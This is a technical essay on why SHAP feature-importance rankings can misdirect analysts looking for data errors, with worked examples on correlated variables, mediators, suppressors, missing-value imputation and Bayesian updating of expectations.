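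The result also depends on whether the model includes a similar column. Suppose the rent model includes heating cost, which has a correlation of 0.9 with size but no effect of its own on rent. With correct data, the regression gives heating cost an importance of zero. If 10 per cent of the sizes belong to other flats but the heating costs are correct, the regression uses heating cost to make up for the wrong sizes. This halves the importance of size, so that size and heating cost get about $99 each and both rank behind distance. If the faulty merge had moved both columns together, size would have kept its $180, because heating cost would have been wrong in the same rows and could not have made up for the errors.

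### Credit shared among similar columns

Similar columns split importance between them, even when every value is correct. Suppose a variable has an importance of 1.0 and the next three have 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the dataset contains the top variable twice and the model relies on both copies equally, each copy gets 0.5, so the most important variable appears only in fourth and fifth place.

Survey data often contain such near-copies. In the table from the preprint, on the effect of an extra year of education, the father's occupation appears in six codings:

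| Coding of the father's occupation | Rank of 34 | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Status score | 4 | 0.047 |
| International code | 6 | 0.026 |
| Four-digit code | 11 | 0.013 |
| International code, two digits | 18 | 0.007 |
| Two-digit code | 24 | 0.003 |
| One-digit code | 32 | 0.000 |
| All six | | 0.096 |

Sex ranks second with 0.083, but the father's occupation as a whole accounts for more of the weighted splits. The mother's occupation also has six codings, and they add up to 0.083, the same as sex, although the highest ranks only seventh. A reader who expected parental background to matter and looked only at the top three rows would have wrongly suspected a fault. Cut-point bias may slightly inflate the sums for both parents' occupations.

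Split counts for similar columns can be added directly because they are shares of one total. With SHAP values, the analyst should add the columns' values for each person before taking the absolute value, because two similar columns can have values with opposite signs for the same person, which partly cancel.

Chance can determine which of two nearly identical variables ranks higher. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across 50 models of a breast-cancer dataset. The largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48 per cent of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.99, flipped 28 per cent of the time. Published studies had presented the order of these pairs as a stable result. If an expected variable has a near-copy ranked above it, you can infer almost nothing about its data from its low rank.

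### A later cause that absorbs an earlier one

When a model includes both a cause and its mediator, the mediator can receive the importance that would otherwise go to the cause. In the tutoring example, tutoring scored zero because the model also included knowledge of the syllabus.

In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) simulated 10,000 cases with eight predictors and an outcome. One predictor, X, influenced the outcome only through a mediator. X had a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome, but its coefficient was about zero in a linear regression with all eight predictors.

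In the random forest, almost all of the SHAP importance went to a variable that the outcome causes, which makes that variable a leak by the causal definition. The real causes, including the mediator, all looked unimportant. An analyst who finds several expected variables missing from the top at once should therefore check the top-ranked variable before the columns of the missing ones.

When Vowels then removed the leak, the regression and a neural network relied mainly on the mediator and one other direct cause. X became important in both models only after Vowels also removed the mediator, and it shared that importance with a variable that depended on the mediator. The forest's importance scores remained hard to predict. Removing a suspected mediator and checking the importance scores again can therefore show that it was masking an earlier cause, but the test may fail with a forest.

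Something similar may explain why parental schooling ranks low in the preprint, with the mother's schooling 14th and the father's 21st. Parents' schooling affects which jobs they get, so the twelve columns on parental occupation may already contain most of the information in parental schooling that helps predict a child's gains from education.

A data error such as a faulty merge lowers the plain correlation between a variable and the outcome, whereas a mediator that absorbs the variable's importance leaves it intact. A correlation of 0.92 would therefore rule out a data error in the column for X. Vowels recommends mutual information for this check. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it also picks up curved relationships. Neither measure works as directly for a heterogeneity model, since nobody observes the true treatment effects.

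### Small groups

Like the brain-death code, a variable that concerns few people gets a low mean absolute SHAP value even if it matters greatly to them. Suppose membership of a group changes the predicted effect by g and a share s of the sample belongs to it. In a linear model, each member has a SHAP value of g(1 − s) and everyone else has one of −gs. The average absolute value is:

2s(1 − s)g

If 3 per cent of people belong to the group and membership raises the effect by $10,000, the importance of group membership is $582. If the effect differs by only $1,200 between men and women, with equal numbers of each, the importance of sex is $600, so it ranks higher.

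Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander origin, which many readers would expect to matter, comes last in both versions of the Australian study, with a score that rounds to 0.000. Indigenous people are only a few per cent of Australia's population, so a split on this variable separates few cases and gains the forest little overall. Many forest programs also don't allow splits that leave one side too small.

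The sample may include too few Indigenous people to show whether the effect of education differs for them. If 3 per cent of the preprint's 15,360 people were Indigenous, the group would number about 460. The average effect of a year of education was $5,753, with a standard error of $316, and scaling roughly by sample size gives a standard error of about $1,800 for this group. Its effect would have to differ from everyone else's by some $3,600, nearly two-thirds of the average effect, before the gap stood out clearly from chance. The score of 0.000 could reflect a miscoded column, a group too small for the forest to separate, or no real difference. An official planning education policy for Indigenous students should not treat the score as evidence that they gain as much as other students.

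Plots that show each person separately make such variables easier to find. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) modelled the risk of death among 14,407 Americans using 79 variables. They plotted each person's SHAP value as a dot, and many medical tests with a low average importance had a long tail of people whose abnormal result sharply raised their predicted risk. These tails always pointed towards higher risk, which they take to mean that a measurement far out of range can shorten a life in many ways, but that few measurements identify people who will live unusually long.

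### When the expectation is wrong

Sometimes the data and the model are fine and the analyst's expectation was wrong. This happens easily with a causal forest, because a strong cause of income doesn't necessarily change how much a degree raises income.

An expectation can also go out of date. Lundberg and colleagues trained another model to predict how long hospital procedures take. Knowing whether a patient had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, made the predictions more accurate at first, but it gradually became less useful and eventually made them worse. New technology and staffing had changed how long a common procedure for the condition took. A surgeon who remembered the old durations might have blamed the data, even though the records were correct.

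If a well-established risk factor is missing from a ranking, that is a better reason to check the data than the absence of a factor that merely seemed plausible, because a surprise is stronger evidence of an error when the earlier belief was stronger. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested both established and unexpected relationships using data from a stroke trial. All 17 relationships involving well-known risk factors, such as age and loss of consciousness, held in patients who joined the trial later. Of 601 unexpected relationships that a language model read out of the prediction models, only 11 per cent held.

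### Faults that explanations have exposed

Lundberg and colleagues planted an error in the hospital data to see whether SHAP could reveal it. The data covered 147,000 procedures and 2,185 variables. They trained the model on the first year, then ran it on the next three years as if the hospital were using it. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13.

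The swap did not show up in the model's overall error. The researchers then applied SHAP to the error instead of the prediction, dividing the error on each procedure among the variables. A variable got a negative value if it reduced the error and a positive value if it increased it. When they plotted the values for room 6 over time, the line changed clearly at the swap.

An ordinary importance ranking would probably have missed the error. The model had already been trained, so it kept adjusting its predictions for each room by the same amount, but applied the adjustments to the wrong procedures. The formula for faulty merges doesn't apply either, because it describes a model that learns from the wrong rows and so relies on the variable less. If the wrong rows arrive after training, the coefficient doesn't change, and a variable could be wrong for every patient without losing any importance.

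The same plots also revealed a fault that the researchers had not planted. Soon after the simulated launch, the variable for general anaesthesia suddenly began to add to the error. The researchers traced this to a previously undiscovered, temporary configuration problem in the hospital's record system that had affected some of the procedures.

Rich Caruana and his colleagues have found data errors with a different approach, using "glass-box" models, which an analyst can read directly. Their explainable boosting machine gives each variable a curve that shows how much each value adds to the predicted risk, and mostly just adds the curves together. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, including Caruana, 2023) describes two errors found this way.

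In data on deaths from pneumonia, the curve for heart rate showed a raised risk between 38 and 125 beats a minute, which includes every normal resting heart rate. The dataset contained no recorded heart rates in that range. Heart rate was missing for 91 per cent of patients, apparently because staff had not recorded normal values, and the missing values appeared as zero. As a result, the curve showed the lowest risk at a heart rate of zero. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem.

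This fault might also have shown up as a low rank. The curve lowers the risk score of the 91 per cent by 0.04. Contributions in such a model average zero, so the other 9 per cent must have an average contribution of about 0.40. The mean absolute contribution is therefore only about 0.07, and a doctor who expected a vital sign to matter more might have asked why. But the article does not report where heart rate ranked, and the odd shape of the curve was what revealed the error.

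The second error involved the P/F ratio, which measures how well a patient's lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Sixty per cent of the intensive-care patients had no measurement, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 323.6. By the formula above, this should have reduced the variable's importance by 60 per cent. But doctors tend to skip the test when a patient's oxygen seems good, so the patients without a measurement were unusually healthy. The model therefore linked values of almost exactly 323 to low risk, and the curve dips sharply at that point. In effect the column also recorded whether a doctor had seen a reason to order the test, and that extra information can raise a variable's rank.

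The dip barely affected the model's accuracy, but it was dangerous. A patient with a measured ratio of 323 had impaired lungs, and the model would have classed that patient with the healthy ones. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values a separate code, such as −1, so that the model can treat missing and measured values differently. They also wrote a program that looks for spikes or dips at a variable's average, and it flagged 4 of the 13 continuous variables in the intensive-care data.

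More sophisticated ways of filling gaps did not solve the problem. Two methods that estimate each missing value from the patient's other measurements gave many healthy patients ratios well below the true values, which were probably near 1,000. The errors affected a wider range of patients, so there was no single dip to notice. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, found that the choice of method for filling gaps changes the SHAP values, and that the method with the most accurate predictions does not necessarily give the most accurate SHAP values. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) considers data from several sites, some of which lack whole groups of variables. Filling the gaps before computing Shapley values systematically biased the results, with a mean squared error up to 3.1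 times that of methods that left the gaps unfilled.

The Australian study replaced missing values with the median. Rehill and Biddle acknowledge in the preprint that this was suitable only for a demonstration, and they knew of no research on how this affects a causal forest. They add that a forest could learn to recognize the filled-in value, as the intensive-care model did. They considered the data fairly complete, so the effect on their ranking may be small.

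Language models can now do some of this inspection. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues showed in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) that language models can describe the curves of a glass-box model and help debug it. Liu and Yang went further and gave GPT-6 Astra access to models that it could query but not look inside. They trained eight models on the stroke data and made 24 faulty copies. Some copies underestimated the risk of one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary value. A swapped code in the data would also reverse a risk factor's effect, although Liu and Yang altered the models, not the data.

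GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 24 models three times. It found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 runs and listed it first in 68. All three failures were on the same model, which had the weakest of the reversed effects. A program written to look for the three kinds of planted fault found all 24. GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds, so the test does not show how well it would find a kind of fault it had not been told about.

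It also reported an average of 17.3 problems per run in models with no planted fault. Most of these reports were about tree-based models, whose predictions naturally move in small steps. Across all the models, 60 per cent of the reports that a program could check failed, mostly because the step was real but too small to count.

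## Why a ranking can raise a false alarm or miss a fault

A ranking can lead an analyst to suspect a harmless variable or overlook a harmful one, even when the data are correct and the model fits well. Some of these errors come from how analysts compute attributions. Others occur when a reader takes a correct description of the model as a description of the world.

### Variables that cancel noise

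Suppose one instrument records a signal plus noise and a second records only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

Suppose x₁ is the signal plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone. The best predictor of the signal is x₁ − x₂, which recovers it exactly. If the signal and the noise are independent, x₂ alone does not help predict the signal. But if each has a variance of 1 and we measure importance as the absolute coefficient times the standard deviation, x₁ scores 1.41 and x₂ scores 1, so x₂ gets 41 per cent of the total importance. If the noise instead has a standard deviation of 3, x₂'s share rises to 49 per cent.

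Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model has to adjust each reading for the patient's age. Age can then rank high, and a doctor who knows that the disease is equally common at all ages might suspect a fault.

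Haufe and colleagues propose testing attribution methods for the statistical association property. A method has this property if every variable it gives importance to is statistically associated with the outcome. The April 2026 version of their paper lists eleven methods and measures that give importance to suppressors, including Shapley values, permutation importance and LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested popular methods on artificial data, and many performed poorly when suppressors were present.

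Glass-box models have the same problem, because the best linear model also has a large coefficient for x₂. Drop-and-retrain importance would also be high for x₂, because a model without x₂ can explain only half of the signal's variance in the first example. An analyst who deleted x₂ as irrelevant would therefore make the predictions much worse.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts cannot straightforwardly use such attributions to decide whether a model is correct. An expert can still recognize a leak, such as the palliative-care code, by its timing. But a high rank for a variable with no known link to the outcome is only weak evidence of a fault. Similarly, a hiring model in which sex ranks high may favour one sex, or it may use sex to remove irrelevant differences from another variable.

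Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a suppressor can also appear to have an absurd effect. They simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose:

Glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Fifteen per cent of the patients have diabetes, carbohydrate intake averages 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. For a patient with a glucose reading of 129, the chance of diabetes is 15 per cent if they ate the average breakfast, 99.8 per cent if their intake was 10, and less than 0.01 per cent if it was 110. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes becomes unlikely. The SHAP values correctly describe this reasoning, but a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

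Glucose is a collider here, since both breakfast and diabetes influence it. Looking at breakfast alone avoids the problem, because breakfast intake is not associated with diabetes unless the model also includes the glucose reading. However, as Martin and Haufe point out, checking variables one at a time misses those that matter only in combination. If a stairway lamp has a switch at each end and each switch is equally likely to be up or down, neither position alone helps predict whether the lamp is on, but the two together determine it.

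One remedy changes the Shapley formula. When calculating breakfast's contribution, the revised formula treats glucose as if someone had set its value, rather than as a reading produced by breakfast and diabetes. Breakfast then gets no importance. The calculation requires a causal diagram of the variables, which an analyst also needs in order to identify a bad control.

### How a variable is coded

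An analyst can change a variable's importance by recording it differently. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied this with 2018 census survey data on 46,144 people in Virginia. They trained boosted decision trees to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

In one demonstration, researchers kept the trained classifier fixed and changed only the ages used for the explanation. They divided the age range into 12 equal-width bands and replaced each person's age with the median age in the band. For one person, age fell from first to fifth in the ranking. The plot caption gives age's weight as 0.99 before the change and 0.37 after, although the text gives the first figure as −0.59.

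For example, in the earlier rent model, a flat of 70 square metres that is 3 kilometres from the centre has a predicted rent of $1,600. Its size accounts for $400 of the difference from the average, and its location for $200. Suppose an analyst replaces its size with 55 square metres, the median of a wide size band, and the average recorded size stays at 50. Size now contributes only 20 × (55 − 50) = $100, so location ranks first. The model has not changed, but the predicted rent is now $1,300, so the SHAP values explain the predicted rent of a smaller flat.

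Hwang and colleagues call an explanation faithful if its values still add up to the original yes-or-no classification, which is a weaker requirement than matching the original score. Both rents in the example are above the $1,000 average, so a test that checked only whether the flat was more expensive than average would miss the change.

In a separate set of experiments, the researchers retrained the classifier on the banded ages. Age moved by as much as 20 places in the ranking for some people, and where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. A move of 20 places is possible with only eight original variables because the researchers gave each category of a variable, such as each occupation group, its own column. Age generally became more important as the number of bands increased.

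When a model is retrained on broad age bands, age may be right to rank lower, because the model has less information about it. When the classifier is fixed, age ranks lower because the explanation codes it differently. An analyst who finds an expected variable far down a ranking should therefore check how the model received it and whether the explanation used the same coding. An interested party can also manipulate an explanation to hide a variable's influence, so a low rank from such a source does not prove that the model ignores the variable.

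### What replaces an unknown value

Marginal SHAP fills in unknown variables with values from the whole dataset, which breaks their correlation with the known variables. Conditional SHAP keeps that correlation by using values only from cases that match on the known variables.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the choice determines whether an unused variable gets any credit. Two variables, x₁ and x₂, always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. The table works through the case where both variables equal 1.

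| Quantity | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither variable known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only x₂ known | 1 | 0.5 |
| Output with both known | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| SHAP value of x₂ | 0.25 | 0 |

Before the last two rows, only the third row differs. If the correlation is kept, knowing x₂ reveals x₁, so x₂ gets half the credit for a prediction it did not affect.

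Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal values are right, because they measure what happens to the output when someone changes the model's inputs. Conditional values can also credit a variable the model doesn't use, which others see as an advantage. If a lender's model uses postcodes but not race, for example, conditional values can credit race because postcodes carry information about it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this as a debate about indirect influence. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They found that one version worked better for credit-risk modelling and the other for biological discovery.

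Marginal values are better for finding bad controls, because a variable the model does not use cannot bias its estimates. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also recommends them for debugging, because they can show whether a model relies on a person's weight or on their body mass index. Conditional values would split the credit between the two, so an analyst might investigate the one the model ignores.

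The disadvantage of marginal values is that they require predictions for combinations that may never occur, such as a very heavy person with a very low body mass index. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the model then has to extrapolate beyond its training data. Suppose a second model computes 11x₁ − 10x₂ from Janzing and colleagues' two variables. It gives the same predictions as the first model for every real case, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal. But when both equal 1, its marginal SHAP values are 5.5 and −5, instead of the first model's 0.5 and 0, because the calculation includes cases where x₁ and x₂ differ, which never occur.

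Users may not notice this problem. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several versions of Shapley values and found which one analysts rated clearest. That version also breaks the correlations among the unknown variables, so it strays even further from realistic cases.

Suppressors can receive importance with either marginal or conditional values. In the example where one instrument is noisy and the other, x₂, records only noise, x₂ has 41 per cent of the importance with marginal values. With conditional values, it has 31 per cent if the signal and noise are normally distributed.

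### Sampling noise

SHAP importance is estimated from a limited number of cases, so it has a margin of error. It also tends to be too high, because it averages absolute values, which stops random errors from cancelling. Suppose a variable has no influence, but its estimated SHAP values contain normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $500. Its mean absolute SHAP value would be about $400 instead of zero.

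*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) presents confidence intervals for the mean absolute and the mean squared SHAP value. The method estimates each person's SHAP value, then corrects for errors in that estimate and in the underlying prediction model. For the mean absolute value, it also replaces the absolute-value function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches the original as the sample grows.

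With such an interval, an analyst could tell whether an importance of $600 has a margin of error of $50 or $500. If the margin were $500, it would be unwise to rely much on the variable's rank. The guarantee holds for large samples and requires a bounded outcome. It also requires that any recombination of the inputs could occur in the population, which rules out inputs that are exact copies of each other, such as Janzing and colleagues' two variables.

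The intervals describe the true relationship between the inputs and the average outcome, not the model an analyst has trained. That limits their use for finding faults, since a trained model may depend on a variable more or less than the true relationship does. They would not clear up a false alarm about a suppressor either, because the true relationship also depends on it. The method also requires observable outcomes, so it does not directly provide intervals for a causal forest's heterogeneity model.

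### Equally accurate models with different rankings

A confidence interval for the true relationship also does not measure how much rankings differ between trained models. Features that are nearly copies of each other, such as the cell measurements in the breast-cancer data, can swap places in the ranking from one model to the next, even when the models' predictions are equally accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

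The paper also proves that no method can always avoid the problem. Suppose income ranks above debt in one good model and below it in another. A method that ranks the two features must either give a different order for each model or be wrong about one of them. A method can avoid both only by reporting a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete.

The paper recommends averaging SHAP importance over several retrained models. The number needed depends on the average gap between two variables' importance, Δ, and on how much that gap varies from one model to another, measured by its standard deviation σ:

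Number of models = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

If the gap is half its standard deviation, the formula gives 11 models, and the averaged order then has about a 5 per cent chance of being wrong if the gaps are normally distributed. For interchangeable variables the gap is zero, so no number of models can establish an order.

The problem should be smaller for a causal forest with thousands of trees than for boosted trees. In boosting, each tree builds on the previous ones, so a variable that happens to come first can keep its advantage. In a random forest, the differences tend to even out as the number of trees grows, although the paper gives only an informal argument for this.

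If a hospital uses one particular model, its doctors need to know what that model relies on, even if another training run would have produced a different order. They therefore need that model's own ranking, not an average over several runs. The average is more useful to an analyst choosing which variables to investigate, because a bad control might rank low in a single model only by chance.

### The impossibility theorem

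*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a different limit on what an explanation of one prediction reveals about the model's behaviour for similar inputs. Suppose someone uses a variable's SHAP value to decide whether a small change in that variable would change the prediction. Under the theorem's conditions, no rule based on the SHAP value can guarantee better results than random guessing.

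Two invented models that score loan applicants by age alone show why. With only one variable, the SHAP value of age is the applicant's score minus the average score. The applicant is 40 years old and has a score of 10 in both models:

- The first model gives 10 points to everyone aged 35 to 45 and none to anyone else. If a quarter of applicants are in that range, the average is 2.5 and the SHAP value is 7.5. Yet being a year older or younger would make no difference to this applicant.
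- The second model adds a point for every year of age, and the average score happens to be 10. The SHAP value is zero, although every additional year would raise the score.

SHAP compares the model's prediction for the applicant with an average that includes its predictions for people of very different ages. The size of the SHAP value for age therefore may not reflect how the prediction changes near age 40.

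The theorem has three main conditions:

- The attributions must add up to the prediction minus the baseline average. In a model that simply adds up a separate function of each variable, each variable must also get the attribution that it would get by itself. Bilodeau and colleagues call these properties completeness and linearity, and SHAP has both.
- The variable must be able to take a range of values around the case in question, and some of the baseline data must lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
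- The type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any given way near the case and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

*The Attribution Impossibility* wrongly describes the theorem as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. The theorem is about methods that have both.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every model of the given type, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks for each dataset, took 20 cases, and varied one variable at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They then checked whether the attributions correctly showed if the output was sensitive to that variable, and whether raising or lowering the variable would increase the output. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the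 experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did much better on some of the tabular datasets.

These results matter most for Rehill and Biddle's suggestion that people could check the explanation of their own case. A person may be wrong to read a positive SHAP value for schooling as a sign that more schooling would have raised their estimated effect. The theorem does not cover importance rankings over a whole dataset, or whether a variable leaks the answer or is a bad control. In both loan models, age would have a substantial mean absolute SHAP value, so a ranking would correctly show that the models use it.

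Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, show that whether an explanation is informative depends on the complexity of the model. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other cases that the prediction being explained would have allowed on its own. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can isolate any finite set of other cases in tiny groups and predict anything for them without changing the SHAP values of the case in question. If the depth has a known limit, SHAP becomes informative.

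This is a modest success, because an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out very little. The result also covers only single trees, not forests. Günther and colleagues add that the negative results may not be a big problem for people who use explanations to explore data or debug code. That supports using SHAP to look for possible faults, as long as the analyst confirms them another way.

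*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs include a group of correlated features, and it proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead. It criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for assuming complex models and offering only negative results, but they do offer one remedy, which is to change the inputs and run the model again. In their example with ten variables and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of cases where the model is sensitive, with no false alarms. This works because the user tests the behaviour in question directly.

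### A correct ranking of a misleading relationship

An attribution can describe a model accurately and still mislead someone who wants to know what to do. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues described models trained on pneumonia patients that had learned that those with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real. Hospitals considered these patients high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

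Suppose, using invented numbers, that 15 per cent of the asthma patients would die with ordinary care, compared with 10 per cent of the others. Intensive care reduces the asthma patients' death rate to 5 per cent. A model that predicts 5 per cent is accurate as long as the hospital keeps giving them intensive care. If the hospital used the predictions to decide who could safely go home, it would send away the patients who most needed care.

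A ranking alone might not reveal the danger, because it omits the direction of the effect. A doctor who expected asthma to matter would find a high rank reassuring whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk. A rule-learning system first revealed the pattern in a mid-1990s project, when it produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues later built a glass-box model that showed the same pattern. An expert can also remove or correct the asthma term in such a model.

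In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of the SHAP software's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated data on 10,000 customers, so the true effects are known. They trained a boosted-tree model on eight variables to predict who would renew a subscription. The model's three most important variables were the customer's discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs reported. The table compares the SHAP values of these three and of the regional economy with the true effects.

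| Variable | Relationship with renewal in the SHAP values | True effect | Reason for any difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Small and positive | Sales staff give bigger discounts to customers who need the product less |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None | Spending depends on product use and on how recent the last upgrade was, which both affect renewal |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product more report more bugs |
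| Regional economy | Positive | Positive | No important difference |

An unmeasured confounder, the customer's need for the product, explains the misleading results for discounts and bug reports. Advertising spending has no unmeasured confounder, because the model includes both variables that determine it. The model still relies on spending because it is a convenient summary of those two variables. The SHAP values for the economy are a good guide to its effect because, in the simulation, the economy is unrelated to the other causes of renewal.

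These results are not a fault if the company only wants to forecast renewals, but they become one when a manager uses the same model to decide what to change. The results for discounts and bug reports would probably make the manager suspicious, since nobody expects bugs to keep customers loyal. Dillon and colleagues point out that the result for advertising is more dangerous because it seems natural that advertising would increase renewals, so the manager might discover the mistake only after spending more on it.

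## Checking an explanation against what one already believes

As the subscription example shows, people's existing beliefs determine which results they re-examine. Rehill and Biddle left open whether to revise the belief or the model when the two conflict. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is one way to weigh the two.

### What an absent variable is worth as evidence

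Suppose an analyst expects a variable near the top of a ranking and doesn't find it there. To judge how likely a data error is, the analyst needs to know how common errors are, how often an error keeps a variable off the top list, and how often a variable is missing without any error. For illustration, let 5 per cent of variables contain an error. Let a variable be absent from the top list in 60 per cent of cases with an error and 15 per cent of cases without one. Then:

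P(error | absent) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) = 0.17

A variable's absence raises the chance that it contains an error from 5 to 17 per cent. The chance remains low because errors are rare to begin with, even though absence is four times as common among variables with an error as among those without one. Among 2,000 such variables, 100 would contain an error, and 60 of those would be absent. Of the 1,900 without an error, 285 would also be absent.

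Those 285 absences have different causes. Suppose the analyst was wrong to expect 190 of the 1,900 sound variables to matter, and 171 of those 190 are absent. The other 114 absent variables do matter, but a near-copy or a mediator took their place, or they were left out by chance. The table compares this case with one where the expectations rest on well-established knowledge, so only 19 of the 1,900 are wrong. All the numbers are invented.

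| Reason for the absence | Ordinary expectations | Well-established expectations |
|---|---|---|
| The data contain an error | 60 (17%) | 60 (30%) |
| The expectation was wrong | 171 (50%) | 17 (8%) |
| The variable matters, but something else lowered its rank | 114 (33%) | 125 (62%) |
| All absences | 345 | 202 |

When a ranking contradicts an ordinary belief, the belief is most likely what is wrong. When the belief is well established, an error in the data is more than three times as likely as a mistaken belief. The most likely explanation in that case, though, is that the data and the belief are both sound and the ranking has attributed the effect to another variable.

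An analyst doesn't have to resolve the conflict immediately. A 17 per cent chance of an error justifies opening the column and counting its missing values, which may take a few minutes, but not deleting the column or announcing that the data are faulty. How much evidence the analyst needs depends on how much harm or wasted effort the next step would cause if the suspicion were wrong.

Finding a variable where the analyst expected it is only mildly reassuring. With the same numbers, 40 of the 100 faulty variables appear on the top list, along with 1,615 sound ones. A variable on the list therefore has a 2.4 per cent chance of being faulty, about half what it was before the analyst saw the ranking.

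Bayes' rule cannot change a belief that someone holds with complete certainty. If a man is certain how his father influenced his career, he will count every conflicting SHAP value against the model. The explanation then can't work as a check, because he will keep his belief whatever the SHAP values are.

### Writing expectations down first

Analysts usually expect more than one variable to appear on the list. If there are no errors and each of ten expected variables independently has an 85 per cent chance of appearing, all ten appear about 20 per cent of the time (0.85¹⁰). At least one is therefore absent about 80 per cent of the time.

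Finding that at least one variable is absent is therefore little evidence of an error in the dataset. If each of the ten variables has a 5 per cent chance of containing an error, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does before the analyst looks at the ranking. Learning that at least one variable is absent raises that chance only to 43 per cent. Real expectations are also not independent, because a top-ten list has only ten places and each near-copy on it leaves less room for the other variables.

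These calculations assume that the analyst formed the expectations before seeing the ranking. In the published Australian study, 23 of the 33 variables must fall outside the top ten, whatever the data. An analyst who saw the ranking first could find several among those 23 that seem as if they should have ranked higher. The 15 per cent figure would then no longer apply, because the analyst would have chosen those variables because they were outside the top ten.

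People can also find an explanation for a result once they know it, whichever way it went. Rehill and Biddle found that older people gained more from a degree than younger people did. They suggested that older graduates may have had more time to benefit, or that younger people now compete in professions where more entrants have degrees. Both explanations are reasonable, but if younger people had gained more, an analyst could have said that employers now reward qualifications more.

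The published article also suggests that people with lower-status fathers gain more from a degree because it gives them more social mobility. The preprint showed the opposite pattern, which an analyst could have attributed to well-connected families helping their children use a degree. In the published article's linear summary of the effects, only date of birth had a statistically significant relationship to the size of the effect, so the social mobility explanation may account for a pattern that arose by chance.

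An analyst can guard against this by writing down expectations before fitting the model. For each variable, the notes should give the expected direction, how confident the analyst is, and whether the data contain a near-copy or mediator that could receive the attribution instead. They should also fix the length of the top list, because an analyst who chooses the cut-off afterwards can choose whether a result needs investigating. For example, sex ranks 19th in the published table, so an analyst who had said "top ten" would have to investigate it, but one who had said "top twenty" would not.

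The expectations in the note may still be wrong, but the analyst can no longer adjust them to fit the ranking, and the note records which ones the ranking met and which it did not.

### When the explanation is about you

A person affected by a policy has different knowledge from an analyst. Consider again the woman whose degree raises her income by an estimated $26,000, compared with an average of $20,000. Suppose she receives this explanation of the $6,000 difference:

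| Variable | Recorded value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 1962 | +$5,000 |
| Father's occupation, status score from 0 to 100 | 22 | +$2,500 |
| Sex | Female | −$1,500 |

She may object that a recorded value is wrong, that a contribution has an implausible direction or size, or that the explanation compares her with the wrong people. Some of these objections reveal much more about the model than others.

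Suppose her father was an engineer, and she discovers that his recorded score of 22 belongs to labouring jobs. She can see the mistake without knowing any theory of education or anything about causal forests, and a birth certificate or an old payslip might prove it. The analyst can then correct the value and rerun the model. If her father's occupation now contributes −$1,500 and nothing else changes, her estimated effect falls from $26,000 to $22,000.

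Her correction may also reveal errors in other people's records. If the error came from a conversion table that assigned the wrong score to every engineer, rather than from a typing mistake in her record, it affects everyone whose father was an engineer.

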